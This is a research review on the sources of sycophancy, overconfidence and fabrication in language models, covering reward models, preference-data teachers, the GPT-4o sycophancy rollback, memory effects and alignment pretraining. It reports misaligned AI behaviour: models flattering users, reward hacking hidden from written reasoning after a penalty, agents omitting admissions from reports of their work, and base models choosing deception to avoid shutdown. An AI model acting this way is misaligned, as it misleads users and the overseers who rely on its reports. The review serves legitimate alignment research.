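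Other rewards can lower agreement much further. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) sampled a group of responses to each true-or-false question, each containing an answer and a guess at how the group would answer. A response received a higher reward if its answer was more common than the group's guesses predicted and if its guess was accurate, so the researchers didn't need to supply the correct answers. The rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, about as far as when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. A reward can evidently remove most of this behaviour on such questions, but this doesn't mean that a reward caused it.

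### Confidence and hedging

The evidence of a biased reward is more direct for confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score differently phrased answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements ("It's…") scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's…") 0.82 and hedged ones ("I think it's…") −1.86. If these are Bradley–Terry rewards, the gap between the plain and hedged averages corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain statement is preferred.

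The human comparisons behind the reward model show a much smaller bias against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected responses and 4.5% of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so raters disliked hedging but didn't favor certainty in itself. Their dislike may have been reasonable, since hedged answers may have been wrong more often, and Zhou and colleagues didn't control for correctness. The reward model's much larger penalty may come partly from testing it on very short responses, unlike most of those in its training data.

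A penalty on hedging is enough to make an assistant sound overconfident. In another of their experiments, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. When the answer was hedged, they looked it up about 90% of the time. People would therefore rely on a model that stops writing "I think" nearly as often as on one that writes "I'm certain".

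In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to existing responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version of the same response, even when the benchmark labelled that response the worse of a pair. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, neither length nor correctness can explain the preference.

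They then corrected the reward in two ways. One was to train the reward model further so that it preferred high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other left the reward model alone and changed the calculation:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score. An answer that scores 1 point above the recent average gains 1 point if the model states 100% confidence and loses 1 if it states 0%. The gain and loss are swapped for an answer that scores 1 point below average.

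The table shows the calibration error of the models' stated confidence when they answered directly, averaged here over the paper's six question sets. PPO is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for preference training.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| The same, with the corrected reward model | 0.37 | 0.33 |
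| The same, with the changed calculation | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because only the reward model differs. Correcting it lowered the calibration error by 0.09 for Llama and 0.08 for Mistral, with little change in accuracy or in the quality of ordinary conversation. The reward model's bias towards high confidence scores therefore causes some overconfidence. But the SFT models were already badly calibrated, and ordinary PPO hardly changed that. Leng and colleagues write that PPO worsens calibration, but for Llama the error fell on four of the six sets, probably because accuracy rose. The bias seems to do the most harm when the training prompts include a request for a confidence score, because the reward model can then favour answers that state a high one.

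### The models that write the preference data

Olmo 3's released DPO checkpoint gives up correct answers after a bare challenge more often than its SFT checkpoint does. Human taste can't explain this increase, since half of the preference pairs automatically favoured Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone, the model gave up correct answers even more often than the released DPO checkpoint did. Training on the pairs judged by a GPT model produced less than half of the released checkpoint's increase.

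They suspected that the student was learning from the difference between its two teachers. Qwen3 32B abandons a correct answer 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. To test this, they kept the same prompts, had nine models from three families write new responses, and trained students on 15 pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

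Swapping the labels reversed the effect of the training. Before this training, the student gave up 12.5% of its answers. That rose to 35% when Qwen3 32B's responses were marked as better (the detailed results give 38.1%) and fell to 0.6% when Qwen3 0.6B's were marked as better.

This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of training stages. The prompts, responses, objective and amount of training all change between SFT and DPO, so any of them could be responsible for a difference. Here both students started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same prompts and responses with the same objective. Only the labels differed, so they must have caused the gap.

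The result also held on a second base model. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, preference training raised the model's rate from 11.4% to 27.0% instead of lowering it. This largely explains why the two pipelines changed the rate in opposite directions, and it suggests that the choice of models that wrote the data mattered more than any human preference for agreement.

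It is less clear what the students picked up. In most pairs, the larger teacher was also the more sycophantic one, so the results could reflect something else about large models. Four pairs separate the two explanations:

| Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
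| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |

The percentages in brackets are the teachers' own rates. The OLMo students followed the more sycophantic teacher, although it was the smaller one. The Qwen students instead became more sycophantic when the preferred teacher was the larger but slightly less sycophantic one. In all the other pairs, both explanations correctly predict whether the student's rate ended above or below 12.5%. The teachers' sycophancy is a plausible cause but not the only one, and more pairs like these four would help settle the matter.

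Swapping the labels also lowered the student's MMLU score. The student that learned to imitate Qwen3 0.6B scored 39%, compared with 58% for the one trained on the original labels, partly because it often failed to answer with a letter. It still gave up 82% of its answers when the user named a wrong option. The fall to 0.6% applies only to challenges that name no alternative.

### A signal in apparently neutral data

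Blank and colleagues found no examples of capitulation in Olmo 3's preference data, though one would expect data that teach capitulation to contain some. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 examples. In those 11, the user was asking for a legitimate change and both responses complied.

They also tested Shapira and colleagues' account, in which the labels reward agreement in general. A language model classified 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore favoured correcting the user, yet the student still became more sycophantic. This doesn't refute the theory, which covers the case where labels favour agreement, but it shows that sycophancy can grow when they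 don't.

The researchers also could not find a small set of harmful examples. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in the model's internal activity between the two responses matched the change that DPO had produced, but removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs hardly reduced sycophancy. With random samples of the Qwen pairs, the student's sycophancy rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. This gradual increase is what one would expect if many pairs each contribute a little.

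The formula for DPO suggests how this could happen. If one model wrote every preferred response and another wrote every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is ln(probability under the first model ÷ probability under the second). Training then moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second, including habits that aren't visible in any single example. Consistent with this, six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, whereas fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the sycophancy rate only to 21.3%. It remains unexplained why training on a contrast between ordinary replies should affect how the student responds when a user objects.

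Developers wouldn't find the problem by reading the data. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing both responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy, or from a large and varied pool. They tested student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, so larger models may behave differently.

### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so its scores may reflect preferences it had before it was trained on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in the vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and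 Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct on identical comparisons with identical settings. The gap between them narrowed during training, but with 77,000 comparisons it levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained between models built on Qwen and those built on the other two. Another group's reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve features of the original language model.

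These experiments concern one-word answers about values. Christian and colleagues didn't measure whether reward models inherit a preference for agreement or confident wording, and no study found has done so. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models of different designs favoured agreement on similar shares of prompts, which suggests that the choice of base model may matter less for agreement. A proper test would be to train reward models from several bases on the same comparisons, then have each score the same endorsements and corrections of users' mistakes.

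If reward models inherit such a preference, pretraining would affect two parts of the formula, the assistant's starting probabilities and the reward. Someone comparing an assistant before and after preference training would then attribute the whole change to that stage, even though part of it came from the text used to pretrain the reward model's own base model.

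## Product decisions: user feedback, prompts and release tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company had based part of the reward on users' ratings, and Shapira and colleagues would expect that kind of reward to produce the strongest bias towards agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was built and tested in enough detail to treat the case as a rough natural experiment.

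### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI makes each update by post-training a pretrained base model again. It applies supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. Staff test many small changes separately and then combine them. The changes combined in the April update included some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

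Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Suppose correcting a mistaken user earns 1 unit more reward than agreeing, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.4. With one change the lead is 0.6 and with two it is 0.2, so training still favours correction. With all three it is −0.2, so training favours agreement. Testing each change separately would miss the reversal unless someone measured how much each one reduced the lead.

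OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and launched the model.

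The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test, whether it gets them through better answers or flattery.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. The prompt change did not alter the model's weights, so instructions could evidently suppress some of the behaviour, but OpenAI published no rates showing how much.

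The case is good evidence that decisions made after pretraining can greatly increase sycophancy, although OpenAI doesn't say at which stage it used the "fresher data". Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed, because several things changed at once and they don't have the weights or reward signals needed to repeat the training. The case also doesn't explain the sycophancy that GPT-4o may have had before the update, which OpenAI staff had already been discussing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to change both its training techniques and its system prompts, so the remedy doesn't identify the cause either.

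The faults OpenAI describes are also mostly flattery and emotional validation. It gives no figures on whether the updated model abandoned correct answers more often, stated higher confidence or invented more facts. It does say that, until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether a model could launch. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good.

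### A penalty on what the model admits

A reward or penalty can also change what a model discloses. For example, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) to a model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

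The penalty didn't make the model behave better. Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Mentioned shortcuts fell only from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the wording would have seen a 61% improvement. The penalty may not have caused the increase in shortcuts, because a model can discover more of them as training goes on.

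Ratings can encourage false reports of finished work. If raters mark down an agent's report because it admits that the agent didn't read three files, the agent can get a better rating by reading the files or by leaving out the admission.

### Memory, system prompts and requests for sources

Many assistants store facts about a user and insert them into later conversations. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Two groups have since tested how memory affects sycophancy without changing the models' weights.

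Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement and tailored to one of 953 invented people. They sent the messages to 14 models, both alone and with different text in front. The table shows how much the added text changed inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with the message alone. The conversations were about 32,000 tokens long.

| Text before the message | Change |
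|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversation with an invented person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

Length alone can't explain the increase, since a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. The profile had the largest effect when it came directly before the message. However, some of the extra agreement may be more reasonable than the grades suggest, because some messages contained unverifiable claims about the user's own experience, and a profile of that user might make such claims more believable.

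The profile increased agreement in every model, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some of this variation may reflect the models' different rates without a profile, which ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, because a given change in log-odds moves a rate near zero by very few points. Still, the size of the effect depends on the model, so adding memory can be harmless with one model but harmful with another.

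In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied 38 students who took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or memory profiles of the students, and asked for advice on personal dilemmas. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not indicate any wrongdoing by the user.

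Memory profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, although the full conversations raised its rate by 25%. Neither changed GPT 5.1's rate significantly. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the user also increased agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so not all of the effect comes from information about the user.

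The two studies differ on whether the profile has to fit the message to have an effect. Jain and colleagues adapted a test based on posts from a Reddit forum, so the dilemmas were presumably not the students' own, yet the students' profiles had large effects. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a stranger's profile had almost no effect. The studies used different models, tasks and profiles, and either team could settle the point by running the other's prompts.

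Giving an assistant memory can also lead it to fabricate. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes questions that refer to a plausible but false memory. An assistant that confirms the false memory is both agreeing with the user and inventing a record.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues put their profiles in the system prompt, which can also hold instructions. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess and asking tuned models for citations each had a larger effect than any of these profiles. An interface with a compulsory answer field or a space for references amounts to giving such an instruction with every question. A product team could therefore cause much of an assistant's fabrication without changing its weights, though the model's training determines whether it complies.

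### Leaderboards and engagement

Developers also compete publicly for users' approval. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of replies. In the votes Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, visitors preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, so the more agreeable reply won 59% of the comparisons in which the two differed. At that rate, a model that was always more agreeable than an otherwise equal opponent would be rated about 63 points higher on a chess-style scale.

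A real model would gain less, because in just over half the comparisons neither reply was more agreeable. Some of the preference for agreeable replies may also be a preference for accuracy, since many of the claims deserved agreement. But among Arena voters the preference rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas among Anthropic's paid raters it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Optimizing for Arena votes would therefore push a model towards agreement most strongly where a mistake could do the most harm.

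These figures measure what voters reward, not how developers respond. The GPT-4o update is more direct evidence about developers, because OpenAI launched it on the basis of positive signals from users. OpenAI's A/B tests measured usage patterns, among other things, so a model could look better by keeping people talking, but OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gave usage patterns.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI has since described a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording would still allow OpenAI to optimize for time on site that it considers beneficial, and it doesn't rule out rewarding approval. Ignoring revenue wouldn't remove the problem of flattery, because a user may sincerely approve of a flattering reply that costs the company money to produce.

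### Published rules for behaviour

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched the April 2025 update, but this rule did little without a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganizes the rules around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them, honesty and transparency, requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. This requirement covers all three kinds of overclaiming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which was the fault of the GPT-4o update.

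The new Spec also has several pages on memory and context. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request, and should use this information silently or naturally where possible. Silent use is smoother for the user but makes it harder to tell whether a reply agrees with them because of the evidence or because of their profile.

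The Spec is evidence of what OpenAI intends, not of how its products behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What outsiders would need

Some developers can compare training stages internally. A Google DeepMind interpretability team fine-tuned a pretraining-only model on Gemini's SFT data and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT combined, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. The experiment doesn't cover what the product adds, and outsiders can't repeat it without the checkpoints and data.

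To separate the product from the training, someone has to vary both. Suppose a company releases new weights and a memory feature together, and the rates of unwarranted agreement are:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20% | 25% |
| New weights | 30% | 50% |

Users see agreement rise from 20% to 50% after a release that changes the weights and adds memory. The new weights add 10 points without memory and 25 with it. Removing memory from the new model would therefore lower agreement by 20 points, while restoring the old weights and keeping memory would lower it by 25. Comparing these options requires measurements of all four combinations of weights and memory, and observing the product before and after the release gives only two.

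Outsiders could fill in the table if the developer kept dated versions of the model available, published the system prompt used with each, and showed the exact form in which memories enter the prompt. They could use invented profiles for the tests, so the developer wouldn't have to release anyone's data. These tests would separate the effects of the product from those of the weights. To separate the effect of the thumbs signal from those of the other training changes, OpenAI would also have to retrain the April update without the signal and publish both versions' sycophancy rates under the same prompts.

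## Experiments that swap the pretrained model or change its data

Itzhak and colleagues concluded from cross-tuning that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases in language models. Their method would also suit the study of overclaiming, but it isn't clear that their conclusion would hold there.

### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

The two base models were OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B from Google. OLMo's public instruction dataset, Tülu 2, consists of conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions with answers. The researchers trained each base model on each dataset separately, using three random seeds per combination, which gave them 12 models.

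They then tested these models for 32 cognitive biases by asking each question in two versions. In the test for anchoring, the model decides what share of a company's testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. One version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%, and a biased model then chooses a larger share. Scores run from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do and zero means no systematic shift.

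If biases come from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar bias scores, and if they come from instruction data, models trained on the same instruction data should. To compare the two groupings, the researchers treated each model's scores as coordinates and calculated a silhouette score. Each model's silhouette score is (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b), where a is its average distance to the other models in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The average across models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for a meaningless grouping.

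| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 bias scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Same instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Found by k-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

In every column, grouping the models by base model worked better than grouping them by data. It also worked at least as well as k-means, an algorithm that sorts the models into two groups without using information about their training.

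The last column shows a check on six models that other developers made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B by training them on either Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. These developers changed all the weights, whereas Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The check supports the main result only weakly, because there are just ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so the grouping by base would come out best one time in ten by chance.

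### How much the clusters establish

The pretrained model matters more than the instruction data in these experiments, but neither explains much of the difference between models. On the 32 bias scores, the average distance was 1.18 between models with the same pretrained model and 1.33 between models with different ones, only 12% more. The average distance was 1.24 between models with the same instruction data and 1.28 between models with different data, a difference of 4%.

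Chance accounts for some of the remaining distance. The three copies of OLMo trained on Tülu 2 with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias (preferring things as they are), so a researcher who trained only one copy could have reported an effect in either direction.

The overall pattern also hides differences between biases. The table shows average scores over three seeds:

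| Bias | OLMo, Tülu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tülu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Bandwagon effect | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) clearly depends more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. Changing the pretrained model moved the score by about 0.3, compared with at most 0.03 for changing the data. The choice of data mattered more for the endowment effect (overvaluing things because one owns them). In OLMo, it moved the average score by 0.40, and every copy trained on Tülu 2 scored lower than every copy trained on Flan.

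None of the 32 biases is a form of overclaiming. The closest to sycophantic agreement is probably the bandwagon effect, adopting a view because others hold it. Its average scores differ by less than the scores of individual seeds do, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute it to either the base model or the data. Even if most biases follow the base model, sycophancy could be an exception, as the endowment effect seems to be in OLMo.

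The limited fine-tuning may also have made the base look more important than it is, because a model that training changes only a little will still resemble its base. Google's fully tuned version of T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias, up from −0.03 in the base model. The copies that Itzhak and colleagues trained with LoRA, on 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, scored only about 0.10. These copies reproduced more than 85% of the gain in general knowledge but only a quarter of the change in belief bias.

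An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), found that instruction-tuned models had stronger biases than their base models. In Mistral 7B, for example, the preference for guaranteed outcomes over better but risky ones rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The two findings are compatible, because tuning could bring out biases while the base model determines which are strongest.

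OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so an effect of the base model may not come from its pretraining text. Each model also had only one pretraining run, and the three fine-tuning seeds don't measure how much another run on the same text would have differed.

### Studies that cross other stages

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, included preference training, which Itzhak and colleagues had left out. They used all eight combinations of two models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two training algorithms (DPO and PPO). They measured the trade-off between being informative and being kind, which is close to sycophancy. In a typical question, someone has tasted a friend's cake and privately gives it one star out of five, and the model chooses one of eight things to say, from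 frank to evasive. From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model puts on each goal.

The choice of starting model had the most persistent effect. Preference data shifted the weights in the expected direction but didn't make the two models converge. However, the starting model's effect on the balance between seeming informative and seeming kind depended on the algorithm. After PPO, all four combinations of model and data had a similar balance (about 0.7, where 1 is wholly informative). After DPO, Qwen was close to 1 with both datasets and Llama was lower.

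But both starting models were Instruct versions, so the difference between them includes Alibaba's and Meta's own post-training. The experiment shows that one round of preference training doesn't erase the effects of earlier training, but it can't determine which of those effects came from pretraining.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, started from true base models and found that instruction data had a large effect. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks. They asked the models about topics such as immigration and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In the smaller Llama model, training on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that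 share by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

The models' views reflected the slant of their training data. In WildChat, 72% of the examples on these topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Later preference training on standard datasets changed these views little, apparently because the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar views. When the researchers wrote pairs of responses with opposite views, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points.

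These results are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues. The effect of changing the fine-tuning data depends on how much the datasets differ in ways that bear on the bias being measured, and Tülu 2 and Flan weren't written to differ in anchoring or belief bias. In a similar experiment on sycophancy, the pretrained model would appear to matter most if both datasets treated user objections alike, but the fine-tuning data could appear to matter most if they treated them very differently.

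### When the base and the data interact

Suppose researchers cross-tune two bases and measure how often each model gives up a correct answer when a user objects:

| | Data X | Data Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 20% | 30% |
| Base B | 30% | 70% |

Switching from data X to data Y adds 10 percentage points in base A and 40 in base B. Likewise, switching from base A to base B adds 10 points with data X and 40 with data Y. Switching both adds 50 points. Changing only the base accounts for 10 of these, changing only the data for another 10, and the remaining 30 appear only when both change. So here too, no single percentage of the behaviour is "due to pretraining".

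The interaction also appears in log-odds, so it isn't just an effect of measuring in percentages. Data Y adds 0.54 log-odds in base A and 1.69 in base B. If it had added 0.54 in both, base B would have reached 42% with data Y instead of 70%.

A standard analysis of variance would still attribute 42% of the variation between the four cells to the base, 42% to the data and 15% to their interaction. But those figures depend on which datasets the researchers chose. If they replaced Y with a dataset that gave the same rates as X, the base would account for all of the variation, even though neither base had changed.

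The individual cells are more useful to a developer than the shares. A developer with base B and data Y can lower the rate by 40 points by changing either one. A developer with base A can lower it by only 10 points by switching from Y to X, and may do better to work on something else.

### Changing what the model reads

A more direct test is to pretrain matched models on different text and then tune them identically.

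In 2023 Korbak and colleagues trained models to follow human preferences during pretraining rather than afterwards. They used methods such as control sequences, which mark text as desirable or undesirable so that a model can learn from bad examples without imitating them by default. According to Christian and colleagues' summary, this worked better than aligning models only after pretraining.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a matched experiment to test whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems that do. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first model's data was ordinary web text, and the second's was the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two models' data was ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems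 in high-stakes situations. These systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then described such situations and had the models choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

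| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on the Olmo 3 recipe. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose pretraining data included text about good AI behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the pretraining data therefore survived identical post-training. But the model whose data included text about bad AI behaviour was worse than the ordinary model before post-training and better after it. A disposition measured in the base model may therefore be a poor guide to how the finished assistant behaves.

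Each kind of text had only one pretraining run, and the published error bars cover only different wordings of the prompt. Chance probably doesn't explain the 25-point gap, but it might explain smaller differences. Some of the questions are about sycophancy, but the headline rates combine these with questions about deception, power-seeking and other topics. Choosing between two described actions is also very different from giving up a correct answer in conversation.

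The same design could measure overclaiming, but it would need to control more carefully for what else changes. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they removed with repeated copies of others to keep the amount of text equal. This would be a flaw in a study of fabrication, because Miao and Kearns found that repeating training data can itself reduce hallucination.

### Whether the effects last

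OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a larger model with more demanding post-training. The company took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples and another on 340 million tokens of the bad ones. It then gave both the same SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. A third copy received the same post-training without the documents.

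On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most ordinary chat tests, including a deception test based on real ChatGPT conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly, and at least as high as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies didn't differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by drawing the model's attention to alignment as a topic.

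The two experiments differ in model size, type of post-training and when the models were trained on the documents, so it isn't clear why the effects faded in one of them. Timing alone may not explain it, because when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout.

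Other results are more favourable. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents explaining how they should behave and why, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could generalise to different values, depending on how the documents explained the behaviour. Anthropic reports that 41 million tokens of such documents reduced misaligned behaviour in agents at every amount of fine-tuning it tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

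Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* how fragile such an effect can be. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained models on up to a billion tokens about it. For some models, the text described dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and for others, dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives lead to the same choice, so the examples favoured neither.

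A 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the motives later conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The type of post-training also mattered. In a smaller model, earlier training on text about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 points when the model then learned the task from examples by SFT, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run, and the task is artificial. But they suggest that a disposition from earlier training has the most influence on behaviour that post-training does not determine. SFT data usually do determine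 how much a model overclaims, since almost every example response shows how confidently an assistant should speak.

Few experiments of this kind measure any part of overclaiming. In the closest one, *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works, and gave them all the same SFT. For each of 20 benchmarks, they measured the average probability that a model gave to its chosen answer. They checked whether mixtures that produced more confident base models also produced more confident tuned ones.

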